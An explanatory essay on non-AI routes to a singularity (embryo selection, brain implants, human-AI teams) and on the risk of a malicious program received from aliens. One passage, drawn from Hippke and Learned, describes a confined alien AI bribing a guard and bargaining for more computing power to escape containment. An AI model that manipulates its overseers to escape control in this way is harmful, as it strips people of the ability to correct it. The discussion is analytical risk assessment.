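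Laws on embryo screening differ widely between countries. In a 2019 survey, Karavani and colleagues found that much of Europe allows genetic testing of embryos only when the risk of serious disease is high. Britain keeps a list of conditions that embryos may be tested for. Israel and China don't allow selection for traits such as intelligence. The United States doesn't regulate which traits companies may test for, and according to Live Science it has no agreed standards of accuracy and few penalties for misleading advertising.

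Nucleus is an example of how weak the American checks are. A week before Nucleus launched its new score, the advertising industry's self-regulatory watchdog recommended that the company stop implying that its service can accurately identify which embryo will be the smartest. The watchdog's decisions are only recommendations, and Nucleus said it would appeal this one.

Rules on editing are stricter. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. In 2019 a group of scientists that included Emmanuelle Charpentier, one of the developers of CRISPR, called for a worldwide moratorium on heritable editing, meaning changes that pass to a person's descendants. In 2025 three organisations for cell and gene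 therapy asked for a ten-year ban. A delay of that length is less than half a human generation, though in AI it would span many generations of models.

Public opinion may not preserve these limits. The 2024 American survey *Public Attitudes, Interests, and Concerns Regarding Polygenic Embryo Screening* found that more than three-quarters of respondents approved of screening for cancer, heart disease and schizophrenia. In polls cited in the forum's entry, only 13 to 28 per cent approved of genetically testing embryos for intelligence. But Shulman and Bostrom observe that attitudes to IVF were similar before the first IVF baby was born in 1978, and that approval then rose dramatically. A country that kept its ban would also find it hard to stop parents from travelling to a country without one.

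### An enhanced elite

Vinge hoped that intelligence amplification would be a safer way to the singularity than AI, but he was disappointed. Enhancing individuals, he wrote, "creates a rather sinister elite". People evolved to treat competition as deadly, even in a modern world where losers can copy the winners' methods or join them. Vinge thought a mind built from scratch might be much more benign than one that inherited this tendency.

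A full cycle of embryo sequencing, scoring and selection costs $50,000 to $200,000, according to City News Service, which describes the customers as mainly technology executives, investors and entrepreneurs. At present they are buying a small and uncertain advantage for their children, probably smaller than the one that money and connections already provide. But *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* predicts that if only today's IVF patients had access to gains of 15 to 30 IQ points, their children would dominate the next generation's elite positions.

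Those children would also be well placed to decide who got the next round. If they kept it for their own families, the gap would widen with each generation, even without runaway technological progress. Public funding could prevent this, since the cost of scoring an embryo is falling and most of the cost of iterated selection is fixed. But a government that paid for selection could also choose the traits, and parents have good reason to fear that, because in the early twentieth century several countries forcibly sterilised people whom officials considered mentally unfit.

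In Vinge's more hopeful scenario, humans would become their own successors, and knowledge of their origins would temper any injustice. Enhanced people would grow up in human families and depend on the same institutions as everyone else, so they might have closer ties to ordinary people than emulations would.

They would also have full human rights from birth. Nobody could confine them for testing, erase their memories or switch them off, as developers do with AI systems, and nobody could make them study genetics. If a programme raised 100,000 exceptional children to speed up science, many might prefer music or business, which would weaken the loop.

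Most safeguards would have to come before birth, when the person affected can't consent. A child with a harmful edit lives with it and may pass it on, whereas a company can withdraw a faulty AI model. Embryo selection carries less of this risk because the child has a combination of genes that the parents could have produced by chance. That would no longer be true after ten rounds of iterated selection, and doctors would have no earlier patients to learn from.

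## Brain implants, and teams of people and machines

Implants and computer tools can help working adults, so this kind of intelligence amplification doesn't have to wait for children to grow up. Surgeons have implanted devices that let paralysed people write and control computers, and many people now do their jobs with AI. But no implant has yet made anyone more capable than a healthy person, and in teams of people and machines most of the improvement comes from the machines.

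### Why Vinge expected an easier road

Vinge expected amplifying human intelligence to be easier than building pure AI, because it starts from minds that already work. He thought it was already happening unnoticed, since improvements in how people get information or pass it on add something to their natural intelligence. In 1993, he wrote that someone with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test. That would show that tools can raise a test score, but not that a person with a computer could make inventions beyond any human.

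He suggested that human-machine teams enter chess tournaments, and that people use their intuition to guide computers through problems that programmers usually left to machines alone. He also proposed new "Rules of Order" for networked groups, to keep meetings focused and separate members' expertise from their egos.

Vinge also considered direct links to the brain. He thought these might work at low data rates even if surgeons didn't choose exactly the right neurons, because people learn flexibly. Even 100 bits a second would greatly help stroke patients who would otherwise have to pick from menus. (One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options.) A link to the optic nerve might carry about a million bits a second, but it would require a detailed understanding of how vision works and an enormous web of precisely placed electrodes.

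Adding a fast new channel to those the brain already has would be much harder. Vinge suggested having the electrodes in place while the brain was forming, and proposed experiments on animal embryos. In humans, each such experiment would again take as long as a childhood.

### What implants do in human trials

Brain implants can help disabled people while carrying far less than 100 bits a second. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a man left paralysed and barely able to speak by ALS, a disease of the nerve cells that control movement. Surgeons put 256 electrodes in the part of his brain that controls speech. When he tries to talk, software estimates the sounds he intends and finds the most likely words in a vocabulary of 125,000. Over nearly two years he used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours,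 averaging 56 words a minute, and kept a full-time job. In tests, the system was more than 99 per cent accurate when he tried to speak aloud, at about 31 words a minute. When he mouthed the words silently, he reached about 50 words a minute, but accuracy fell to 96.5 per cent.

Other trials decode attempted hand movements. *Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing with a neuroprosthesis after paralysis* describes how two paralysed people typed by trying to move their fingers. One of them reached 22 words a minute with 1.6 per cent of words wrong, according to Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026). In *A high-performance brain–computer interface for finger decoding and quadcopter game control*, a paralysed participant moved virtual fingers to 76 targets a minute and used the same signals to fly a virtual quadcopter around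 obstacles.

The implant made by Neuralink, Elon Musk's company, has 1,024 electrodes, according to *Advances in Neuromodulation and Digital Brain–Spinal Cord Interfaces for Spinal Cord Injury*. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) relays the company's own results, which are weaker evidence than a trial paper. Participants typed at up to 40 words a minute, and one moved a cursor at over 10 bits a second, slightly faster than a healthy person usually does with a mouse. The man in Card's trial moved his cursor at 2.9 bits a second.

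The table converts typing and speaking speeds into bits using a rule from Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*. They count five characters per word and, because English is predictable, only one bit per character. The speeds for phone typing and conversation come from *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment*.

| Method | Electrodes | Words a minute | Bits a second |
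|---|---|---|---|
| Attempted speech in daily life (Card and colleagues) | 256 | 56 | 4.7 |
| Attempted typing, faster of two users (Brown University) | Not given | 22 | 1.8 |
| Imagined typing, fastest users (Neuralink's figure) | 1,024 | 40 | 3.3 |
| Healthy person typing on a phone | None | 36 | 3 |
| Advanced typist | None | 120 | 10 |
| Conversation | None | 160 | 13 |

Speed has not risen much lately. In 2023 one team had already decoded speech at 62 words a minute with a vocabulary of the same size, and another had reached 78 with only 1,024 words. Since then, the systems have become more accurate and less dependent on researchers to run them, and these improvements matter more to patients than speed.

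### Is the connection the bottleneck?

Nick Bostrom's objection to implants as a route to superintelligence is that healthy people already have good connections to computers. Their eyes quickly deliver data to brain areas that specialise in interpreting it, and they can send instructions back by hand or voice. The slow part is understanding the data and deciding what to do, which a faster connection doesn't speed up.

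Zheng and Meister's measurements support him. They estimate how many different outcomes a person can choose between in a given time, ignoring variations that don't matter to the task, such as how hard a typist hits a key. The result is usually around 10 bits a second. Their best evidence that muscles aren't the limit comes from people who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded. One record holder examined the cube for about 5.5 seconds before covering his eyes. Picking out one of the cube's possible arrangements takes 65 bits, so he took in about 12 bits a second while hardly moving. Such solvers spend about as long looking at the cube as turning it. If their hands were the limit, looking should be much quicker.

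Zheng and Meister put the optic nerve's capacity at up to 100 megabits a second, a hundred times Vinge's figure. They predict that Musk's brain would communicate through an implant at about 10 bits a second, and say he could use a telephone instead.

The figure of 10 bits a second is rough. The estimates range from 5 for memorising binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects. Speech is estimated at 13 or 39, depending largely on how researchers allow for the predictability of language. But even 50 bits a second is only a twenty-thousandth of a megabit a second.

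All these measurements come from people using ordinary bodies, so they can't rule out that people think faster than their bodies can express. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, treats this as an open question but doubts that thought is orders of magnitude faster. Brains evolved to control muscles, and brain rhythms have kept nearly the same tempo in mammals whose brains differ several thousandfold in size. This evidence is indirect, and an experiment with a very good implant would be more convincing.

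Matt Angle of the implant maker Paradromics accepts that behaviour is slow but still wants faster implants. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, he compares them to a speed camera, which needs a sharp picture to read a number plate even though the number is only a few characters long. Paradromics says its device passed more than 200 bits a second in a benchmark test, but that figure measures the hardware rather than a person using it. Angle also argues that people want to see and move, not just receive descriptions and issue commands. These are good reasons to build better implants for patients, but they aren't evidence that a healthy user would invent things faster.

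Suppose a researcher spends a quarter of her working day typing. An implant that made typing instantaneous would let her get at most a third more done. Larger gains would require a device that improved thinking or learning. Jiang argues that nobody could simply copy a pianist's skill into another brain, because the skill depends on the player's own hands, senses and practice. He leaves open whether an implant could write facts directly into memory, which would be a much stronger form of amplification. Present implants only restore abilities that patients have lost.

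### Could implants produce a loop?

Implants would create a feedback loop only if people who had them could develop better implants faster than others could. With a gain of a third or less, the feedback would be weak. Better software can improve an existing implant without more surgery, as it did in Card's trial, but those gains came from AI methods, not from the user becoming more intelligent.

The hardware also changes slowly. The first patient in the BrainGate trials received 96 electrodes in 2004, according to the clinical review *Brain-computer interface*. Neuralink first implanted its device in January 2024, as Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026) reports. That device has 1,024 electrodes, so the count doubled about every six years. At that pace, matching the optic nerve's million fibres would take nearly sixty more years, although a new manufacturing method could shorten this.

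Testing takes years as well. In November 2026 Neuralink said that, after tests on more than 30 people, American regulators had approved its first pivotal trial, the kind that could support an application to sell the device. Silverman notes in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the implant remains experimental. Regulators would have good reason to demand even more evidence before allowing implants for enhancement, because healthy volunteers would have to accept brain surgery for a small benefit.

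### Chess teams and the value of a second opinion

A team of a person and a machine doesn't need a fast connection if the machine can do a lot with a short instruction. A hundred words carry about 500 bits and take an advanced typist less than a minute, but they can start days of work by AI agents. The data rate therefore limits the team little, and it matters more whether the person still adds anything.

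Chess has already gone through this change. In 1998, the year after he lost to Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played a match in which both players could consult computers, much as Vinge had proposed. In 2005 two amateurs with three computers won an online tournament open to any combination of people and machines, against a field that included grandmasters with chess programs. The amateurs were good at deciding which program to trust and which positions to examine further. That advantage faded as the programs improved, and a person who overrules a top program today is usually making a mistake.

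Suppose, for example, that a program chooses a bad move 5 per cent of the time. Its human partner corrects half of these but also spoils 1 per cent of the good moves. The team then makes mistakes on about 3.5 per cent of its moves, fewer than the program alone. If a better program makes mistakes on only 0.1 per cent of its moves, the same partner raises the error rate to about 1 per cent, ten times the program's own. Once the program's error rate drops below about 2 per cent, the partner introduces more mistakes than they correct, even though they play no worse than before.

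### What experiments on human-AI teams found

The same pattern appears outside chess. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

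The result depended strongly on whether people or the AI performed better alone. Where people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 standard deviations. In one set of experiments, the AI identified fake hotel reviews with 73 per cent accuracy, people with 55 per cent and the two together with 69 per cent. When classifying pictures of birds, the AI again scored 73 per cent, but people scored 81 per cent and the combination 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the machine. Explanations and confidence levels from the AI made no significant difference.

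In most of these experiments, a person chose between fixed options after seeing the AI's advice. Combinations did better on creative tasks, but the average gain of 0.19 could be due to chance. The analysis also left out tasks that neither partner could do alone, such as writing with a brain implant, where a paralysed user knows what to say but needs the software to express it.

The AI in these experiments is now several generations old. In more recent evidence from AI research, OpenAI's agents still often needed help from people in 2026, and human researchers rejected two papers that agents had written without human help. But neither result compares people alone, AI alone and the two together on the same work, so we can't tell from them how much a person adds or how quickly that contribution is shrinking.

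A team of people and machines could still take part in runaway improvement, because each advance in AI would make the team more productive. But the AI would drive the process, and the human share of the work would slow it down more and more. Bostrom argues that the ultimate limits of machine intelligence far exceed those of any enhanced human brain. If so, the team is a stage on the way to self-improving AI rather than a separate route to superintelligence.

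### Networks as a collective mind

Vinge thought people greatly underestimated the internet. He compared it to the biologist Lynn Margulis's picture of all life on Earth as a data processor, but a million times faster and with millions of intelligent members. The internet's connections, storage and computing power have since grown enormously, yet there is no clear sign that the network and its users think as one mind. There is also no agreement on what would count as a sign, which makes this the hardest of Vinge's four means to test.

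Zheng and Meister's work suggests one obstacle to making a network of eight billion people work like a brain with eight billion neurons. A single neuron in the cortex can transmit about 10 bits a second, roughly as much as a whole person. But a neuron receives signals from thousands of others at once, while a person can follow only one conversation at a time, even with faster cables.

Better networks can still speed up research by helping people find collaborators and avoid repeating each other's work. In the growth test this would raise λ, but the number of researchers would depend on population and budgets. Groups of AI agents can add members much faster. The 1,200 agents that made contact during OpenAI's test in July 2026 came closer to acting as a single unit than most human networks do, and the group included no people.

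### Who controls the team, and who controls the implant

Without special protection, people keep their place in a team only while they improve its results. In the hotel-review experiment, removing the person would have raised accuracy from 69 to 73 per cent, and a company competing on accuracy would have been tempted to make that change. A law could require human approval, and society might reasonably accept some loss of performance in return for control. But Vaccaro and colleagues note that people often follow AI suggestions without looking for more information. A reviewer who approves almost everything slows the work down without controlling it. Human approval is more useful for deciding whether a goal is acceptable, because judging a goal doesn't require the reviewer to be better than the machine at achieving it.

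Another problem with implants is that the software may detect more than its user wants to express. Jiang points out that a decoder has to distinguish attempted speech from words that a person reads silently, imagines or holds back. Asking the user to confirm each message protects against mistakes but takes time, so the faster an implant is supposed to be, the more tempting it is to let the software guess what its user would have approved.

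The man in Card's trial could correct his sentences and turn on a privacy mode that stopped the system from recording his data. He still needed carers to connect the equipment each day, which took about 20 minutes. Until regulators allowed them to do this without researchers present, he used the system in two to four sessions a week. Afterwards he used it on most days, for an average of 9.5 hours.

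Users also depend on the company that supports the device. Zheng and Meister report that the main makers of implants for blind people went out of business, leaving patients with abandoned hardware in their eyes. Someone whose job depended on an enhanced memory would be more vulnerable, since the supplier could raise its price or withdraw an update. Implants that stimulate the brain would give the supplier more power still, because their settings could affect what the user feels and wants as well as what the user can do.

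## Contact with aliens: what a message could bring, how likely it is and what rules exist

Contact with aliens could lead to a singularity without a feedback loop on Earth, because the aliens would already have done the inventing. Nobody has found any sign of alien intelligence. In the scenario that writers have worked out in most detail, which resembles self-improving AI, astronomers receive a computer program from space, somebody runs it, and it proves far more capable than the people running it.

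### What could arrive

Bradbury's list included aliens who share their know-how. The mildest version is a library that people can read, made up of text, pictures and diagrams. At 100 bits a second, a radio signal could deliver roughly 65 million words a year, more than a large printed encyclopaedia. But people would have to understand the entries, build what they described and test it, all at the speed of ordinary engineering. The design of a far better chip would be of little use until somebody had built the machines to make it. A library would therefore be most dangerous if an entry was both very powerful and easy to carry out. Alexey Turchin, in *The Global Catastrophic Risks of Finding Extraterrestrial AI Message During SETI* (2018), gives a malicious example: instructions to compress 10 kilograms of plutonium as a new source of energy, with consequences for the whole planet. (SETI is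 the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, by astronomical observation.)

A program could do much more than a library, because it can act once somebody runs it. Until then it is only a list of numbers, and its makers can't adapt it to what people do. If they live 1,000 light-years away, any change they make in response to an event on Earth arrives 2,000 years later.

Aliens might also have left an artefact, such as a probe, somewhere in the solar system. *Interstellar Communication. IX. Message Decontamination Is Impossible* (Hippke and Learned, 2018) traces this idea to a 1960 paper by Ronald Bracewell. A probe could hold far more data than a slow radio signal could deliver in a lifetime, and it could answer questions immediately instead of after centuries.

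If aliens or their machines came to Earth, people might have no choice about contact. Anyone able to cross interstellar space would presumably have technology far beyond ours, and the outcome would depend mainly on what the visitors wanted.

Bradbury's other alien route is that we discover a superintelligence and rush to build defences against it. Fear could raise research budgets enormously, but the discovery itself would not keep them growing, so the rush could cause a runaway only by speeding up one of the routes already described.

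### From science fiction to computer security

The astronomer Fred Hoyle wrote about a dangerous program from space in *A for Andromeda* (1961). Astronomers receive the description of a computer and a program to run on it. The machine produces a genetic code, which people use to create a girl called Andromeda. She and the computer develop advanced technology for the military. Some people are suspicious at first, but they want the technology too much to stop. The main characters eventually decide that the computer is hostile and destroy it.

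In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec described a program that spreads itself. It promises its owner new opportunities, makes millions of copies of itself, destroys its hosts and uses the planet's resources to send copies to other worlds. Turchin compares this strategy to that of a virus or a digger wasp.

In 2004 the physicist Richard Carrigan applied the story to computer security. He suggested that a malicious signal might infect the computers analysing data for SETI@home, a project that used volunteers' home computers to search radio data for signals. According to Turchin, programmers objected that computers keep data and programs in separate regions of memory, and that nobody could guess the structure of programming languages invented on another planet. Human attackers sometimes get data to run as a program, but they do so by exploiting a mistake in a specific piece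 of software, which aliens would have no way of knowing about.

In a second article, published in 2006, Carrigan added that a signal might contain bait to make people build a dangerous device themselves. He still believed that a signal could infect computers directly. Turchin finds direct infection implausible and relies on the bait alone. The aliens wouldn't need to know anything about our machines, because they would send the design of their own and people would build it. This answers the programmers' objection, but it also means that the attack can't happen unnoticed, because somebody has to decide to run the program.

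### The parts of the message

Turchin's message has five parts:

1. A beacon attracts astronomers' attention. It might be a star whose light the aliens block in an obviously artificial pattern. A weaker radio signal from nearby carries the rest of the message.
2. A language lesson uses pictures, sent line by line as in early television, with a marker at the end of each line. Photographs of radio components appear next to symbols for them, since anyone who has received the signal must know how to build a radio.
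3. Bait gives people a reason to continue. The aliens might offer cures and cheap energy, power over other recipients, protection from an enemy, or access to a galactic internet.
4. A computer design uses the symbols from the lesson. A few tens of logic elements are enough for a simple machine that can run any program, given enough time and memory.
5. The program runs on that computer. People wouldn't have to build the machine, because an ordinary computer could imitate it.

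The computer design is probably easier to convey than the bait. Mathematics limits the number of ways to build a very simple universal computer, so a receiver might recognise one even from a poor description. Turchin argues that pictures would also be widely understood, because eyes evolved independently 50 to 100 times on Earth. But a picture of a transistor is much easier to interpret than a promise, a threat or an explanation of what the program does. People have designed languages for talking to aliens, and in one of them, CosmicOS, the message is itself a program. A commenter on the forum post *Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create* asks whether anyone has tried CosmicOS on physicists who had never seen it, and the person who replies knows of no such test.

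The attack may not need bait, however, if enough people have the program. Suppose that 1,000 groups each have a copy, and each has a 0.1 per cent chance per year of running it out of curiosity or ambition. The chance that at least one group runs it in a given year is 63 per cent, compared with 1 per cent if only ten groups have it. Turchin also expects governments to race each other. If one country had a message that offered great power, others would hurry to build telescopes to get it too, and they wouldn't believe any promise it made not to run the code.

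### How large a program could aliens send?

The program would have to be a seed AI, Yudkowsky's term for a small starting program that can learn and improve itself until it is far more capable. Turchin suggests a data rate of 100 bits a second, which would deliver 3.2 gigabits (0.4 gigabytes) in a year, not the roughly one gigabit he states. In an earlier version of the article, *Risks of downloading alien AI via SETI search*, he guesses that a seed AI might need only hundreds of kilobytes. For comparison, he puts the part of the human genome responsible for the brain at about 15 megabytes.

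The table gives the transmission time at 100 bits a second and at a rate 2,500 times higher.

| What the aliens send | Size | Time at 100 bits a second | Time at 250,000 bits a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| A seed AI of the size Turchin guesses | 500 kilobytes | 11 hours | 16 seconds |
| The brain's share of the genome, by his estimate | 15 megabytes | 2 weeks | 8 minutes |
| A larger program | 1 gigabyte | 2.5 years | 9 hours |
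| An AI model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each | 1 terabyte | 2,500 years | 1 year |

The last row is an AI that arrives already trained, because a model's parameters are the adjustable numbers that store what it has learned. At the slow rate, astronomers would have to record for 2,500 years to receive the whole signal. The faster rate cuts this to one year, but it requires a wider band of frequencies and, with the same equipment, about 2,500 times the power. The astronomer Jean-Luc Margot (2026) notes in *Results of ten years of UCLA SETI searches* that signals in a very narrow band make excellent beacons but carry little information.

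A small seed avoids these problems but would have to learn almost everything after it arrived. Turchin's comparison with a genome overlooks this. A genome works only inside a living cell that can read it, and the resulting baby needs years of experience before it can outwit anyone. The code that trains a modern language model can also be very short, but training takes vast amounts of text and many expensive chips. Whoever ran a small alien program might therefore have to give it data and computing power for a long time, during which others could notice and object. Aliens may know much more efficient ways to learn, which would shorten this period, but nobody can estimate by how much.

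### Would most messages be dangerous?

Turchin argues that dangerous messages could be the most common kind even if dangerous civilisations are very rare. Humanity spends less than a million dollars on deliberately sending messages to aliens, which he estimates is a hundred-millionth of its resources. A civilisation taken over by a self-copying program would make sending messages its main purpose. He concludes that it would send about ten million times as many signals as a healthy one. If the galaxy had ten million healthy civilisations and one that had been taken over, a signal would be equally likely to come from either kind.

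His figure corresponds to an infected civilisation that spends a tenth of its resources on sending. It also assumes that every healthy civilisation is as uninterested in sending as ours. If healthy ones spent a thousandth of their resources, an infected one would send only 100 times as much. A message would then be equally likely to come from either kind if there were one infected civilisation for every hundred healthy ones.

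The argument is about the share of signals that are dangerous, so it gives no reason to think any signals exist. The louder infected civilisations are, the more strongly our failure to hear anything counts against their existence. Turchin accepts that if there were strong selection among such messages, we should see many signals from different sources, which we don't.

To keep spreading, the program must also reach new civilisations while they are vulnerable. Turchin thinks this period lasts only the few decades between building radio telescopes and building powerful AI. A sender who transmits continuously can reach each civilisation during those decades, but may have to transmit for millions of years before one appears. Turchin calculates that the program could have gone through 50 rounds of copying if civilisations are typically 100 million light-years apart and the first arose 5 billion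 years ago. That is the maximum, because it assumes no waiting for civilisations to appear. An average wait of 100 million years would halve it.

If aliens can travel at nearly the speed of light, they will arrive soon after their signals and have little need of a trick. Turchin therefore considers two situations in which the attack makes sense. In one, interstellar travel is impossible and many civilisations within our galaxy try to influence each other by radio. In the other, travel is possible at a tenth to half the speed of light, and civilisations that control whole galaxies signal across hundreds of millions of light-years. They might cover a billion stars to make a picture, with each star as one pixel. Turchin estimates that such a picture holds about a gigabyte, which requires each star to show one of 256 levels of brightness.

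Turchin calls these combinations of conditions "not very probable" and says people may regard the risk as minor. He recommends precautions anyway because the result could be human extinction.

### When running the program might be worth it

Turchin thinks people should consider running an alien program if humanity is otherwise very likely to die out. Suppose 99 per cent of civilisations at our stage die out, so we have a 1 per cent chance of surviving. Running a program with a 50 per cent chance of killing us and a 50 per cent chance of saving us would make our survival 50 times as likely. *Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create* attributes a similar argument to the AI researcher Paul Christiano. If we expect to build a hostile AI, aliens who also failed to build a safe one can't make things much worse, while aliens who succeeded might save us.

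The arithmetic is correct, but running the program improves our chances only if it is more likely to save us than we are to survive without it. Someone who puts our chance of survival at 80 per cent should refuse to run a program that has only the even chance of saving us that Turchin assumes. Those odds are also hard to justify, because his selection argument implies that most messages could come from programs whose only goal is to copy themselves. If only one program in a hundred would save us, people with a 1 per cent chance of surviving without it would gain nothing by running one.

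People could also wait to run the program, since a repeating signal will still be there in ten years and nobody can count on stopping the program after releasing it. So even someone who accepts Turchin's argument should put off running it until a catastrophe is close and other remedies have failed. A hostile sender would want to prevent that delay and could do so by claiming that disaster is near, which is already one of Turchin's types of bait.

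### Can people study a message safely?

Hippke and Learned argue that nobody can be certain of making a complex message safe. People could print a simple picture or text and study it on paper, where only its meaning could be dangerous. A long technical message would need a computer, and the boundary between data and programs can be hard to draw. Even TeX, software that scientists use to typeset equations, can run any program. If the senders had compressed the message to save time, readers would have to run the aliens' instructions for unpacking it.

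Their main example is a library in the form of an AI, which offers to learn our language and answer questions. They imagine a government running it on an isolated computer on the Moon, with remote-controlled fusion bombs ready to destroy it. The AI offers a cure for cancer in return for 10 per cent more computing power. Later it offers a guard the cure for his dying daughter. If the cure consisted of tiny machines that nobody understood, people would have to decide whether to release them. News of the AI might leak, and a movement to free it might form. This is the general problem of confining an AI, made harder because nobody on Earth helped design it.

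Hippke and Learned conclude that an AI with some chance of escaping in every period will eventually escape. That is true only if people keep running it and the chance doesn't shrink towards zero. If the chance were 0.1 per cent a year, the total would be 1 per cent after ten years and 63 per cent after a thousand. A short experiment would be much safer than a permanent one, though the actual yearly chance is unknown and could be far higher.

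Despite their conclusion, Hippke and Learned strongly encourage people to read an incoming message, because they think the risk is very small and the possible benefit very large, though they estimate neither. People might get much of the benefit without running any alien code, since they could write their own software to display the pictures. Hippke and Learned also advise people who send messages to other stars to include no code, so that the recipients don't face the same problem.

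### Is anyone there?

The Drake equation estimates the number of detectable civilisations in our galaxy by multiplying seven factors. They are the rate at which stars form, the fraction of stars with planets, the number of habitable planets per star with planets, the fractions of those planets that develop life, intelligence and detectable technology, and how long the technology lasts. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) object to the usual practice of choosing a single value for each factor.

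"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" illustrates the problem with single estimates by multiplying nine factors to get the chance that a star has a civilisation. Each factor could lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Taking the middle value of 0.1 for all nine gives each star a one-in-a-billion chance, so a galaxy of 100 billion stars should have about 100 civilisations and would almost never be empty. If a computer instead draws each factor at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21 per cent of the time, because a few low values are enough to make the product tiny.

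The real uncertainty is much larger, mostly because nobody knows how easily life arises. Sandberg and colleagues model the rate at which life begins as a distribution with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. They then calculate the probability that we are alone and update it using different observations.

| What the estimate takes into account | Alone in the galaxy | Alone in the observable universe |
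|---|---|---|
| No observations of aliens or their absence | 52% | 38% |
| No civilisation around 1,000 sampled stars | 53% | 39% |
| No civilisation within about 59 light-years | 57% | 42% |
| No civilisation using most of a galaxy's starlight, in a survey of 100,000 galaxies | 66% | 54% |
| No civilisation has spread to our part of the galaxy | 99.6% | 85% |

The bottom row depends on how likely civilisations are to spread between stars and how sure we can be that we would notice them. The width of the distribution for the origin of life is also a judgement. When Sandberg and colleagues instead combined other scientists' published values, the starting figures fell to 30 per cent for the galaxy and 10 per cent for the observable universe. Even so, the calculation shows that our failure to detect aliens needs no special explanation. The right-hand column matters more for Turchin's scenario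 because messages might come from other galaxies. Sandberg and colleagues' main estimates give a 15 to 61 per cent chance that anyone exists to send one.

Robin Hanson, who wrote *The Age of Em*, and colleagues try to explain why our civilisation appeared so early in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021). If life has to pass through several very unlikely steps to produce a technological civilisation, the chance of success on a planet rises steeply with the time available. With six such steps, doubling the time multiplies the chance by 64. Many stars will last far longer than the Sun, so most civilisations should appear long after ours. Their explanation is that "loud" aliens spread quickly, change the look of the space they occupy and prevent new civilisations from arising there, so a civilisation like ours has to appear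 before they take over.

Their model uses three numbers: how often loud civilisations begin, how fast they expand and how steeply their chance of appearing rises over time. They estimate that such civilisations now control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe's volume and that we could meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years. There is therefore no need to plan for aliens physically arriving this century. They also find that quiet civilisations must be rare, unless hardly any of them ever become loud. We should expect even one other quiet civilisation to have ever existed in our galaxy only if a quiet civilisation's chance of becoming loud is below about one in 10,000.

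Turchin's attack requires ships slow enough for a message to arrive well before them, which is unlikely under this model. Hanson and colleagues infer that loud aliens expand at a large fraction of the speed of light, because we see no regions of the sky that aliens have changed. At 90 per cent of light speed, their ships would already occupy 73 per cent of the volume that their first signals had reached, and at 99 per cent they would occupy 97 per cent. At half the speed of light, they would occupy only an eighth, leaving many more places where people could receive a message before the ships come.

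The inference depends on expanding civilisations being visible. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) disputes this and suggests that machines could spread without changing whole galaxies. Looking for artefacts and weak signals would then make more sense. Hanson and colleagues acknowledge that the changes might be subtle and the expansion slower. They predict that, in that case, astronomers will find the borders of alien regions, which would appear as long circular arcs in the sky.

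Caballero (2022), in *Estimating the prevalence of malicious extraterrestrial civilizations*, estimates that 0.22 civilisations in our galaxy would invade another planet. He counts the countries that have invaded others since 1915, assumes that invasions will keep getting rarer as energy use rises, and multiplies the resulting probability by 15,785 civilisations. The result is very weak evidence about aliens, because the number of civilisations is the kind of single value that Sandberg and colleagues warn against, and the rest comes from a century of human history.

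### What the searches have found

The latest radio searches have found no alien transmitters. In ten years of observations with the Green Bank Telescope in West Virginia, Margot's group recorded about 106 million candidate signals from the direction of more than 70,000 stars, and all of them came from human technology. To test its software, the group added 10,000 artificial signals to the data, and the software found 94 per cent of them.

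If a search of n stars finds nothing, we can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 3/n of such stars have a detectable transmitter. Margot's limit, after allowing for missed signals, is 6.3 in 100,000 for stars within 20,000 light-years, which still allows up to 63,000 transmitters for every billion stars. The limit applies only to transmitters that are always on, point at Earth, use the right frequencies and have at least 2,000 times the effective power of the former Arecibo radar, one of the most powerful radars ever built.

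Margot's search would miss a signal spread over a wide range of frequencies, as a fast data transmission would be. In *A Wideband Technosignature Search of 210,191 Nearby Main-sequence Stars*, Croft (2026) looked for such signals in a survey by the Very Large Array in New Mexico. He found 51 radio sources that appeared to coincide with stars within about 326 light-years. Fifty were natural emitters of known types, and the other turned out not to be at the star. The survey would not have detected a civilisation like ours, because its limit for a typical star is about a million times Earth's present radio leakage.

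Astronomers have also looked for an alien artefact on 3I/ATLAS, a comet from outside the solar system, by searching for radio signals. *Narrowband Radio Technosignature Search toward 3I/ATLAS with FAST* (2026) reports no signal, and Mogensen (2026) reports in *Search for alien technology on interstellar Comet 3I/ATLAS comes up empty* that the Allen Telescope Array in California found none either. Neither search would have detected a probe that was not transmitting.

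*Undetected past contacts with technological species* (2026) points out that people have searched only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations of place, time, frequency and type of signal. The table from Sandberg and colleagues is also a reason for caution, since finding nothing around 1,000 stars raises the chance that we are alone by only one percentage point.

### Rules for a discovery

Scientists have had voluntary rules for handling a discovery since 1989, when the International Academy of Astronautics adopted its first declaration. Garrett, Denning and colleagues (2025), in *SETI Post-Detection Protocols*, describe how the academy shortened it in 2010 and began another revision in 2022. They invited comments on a draft from more than 350 people and received 30 responses on its wording. The most disputed part was whether scientists may reply to aliens. The group strengthened and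 then weakened the restriction over successive drafts, and settled on no reply until international consultations are complete. It also decided not to ask institutions to sign the rules.

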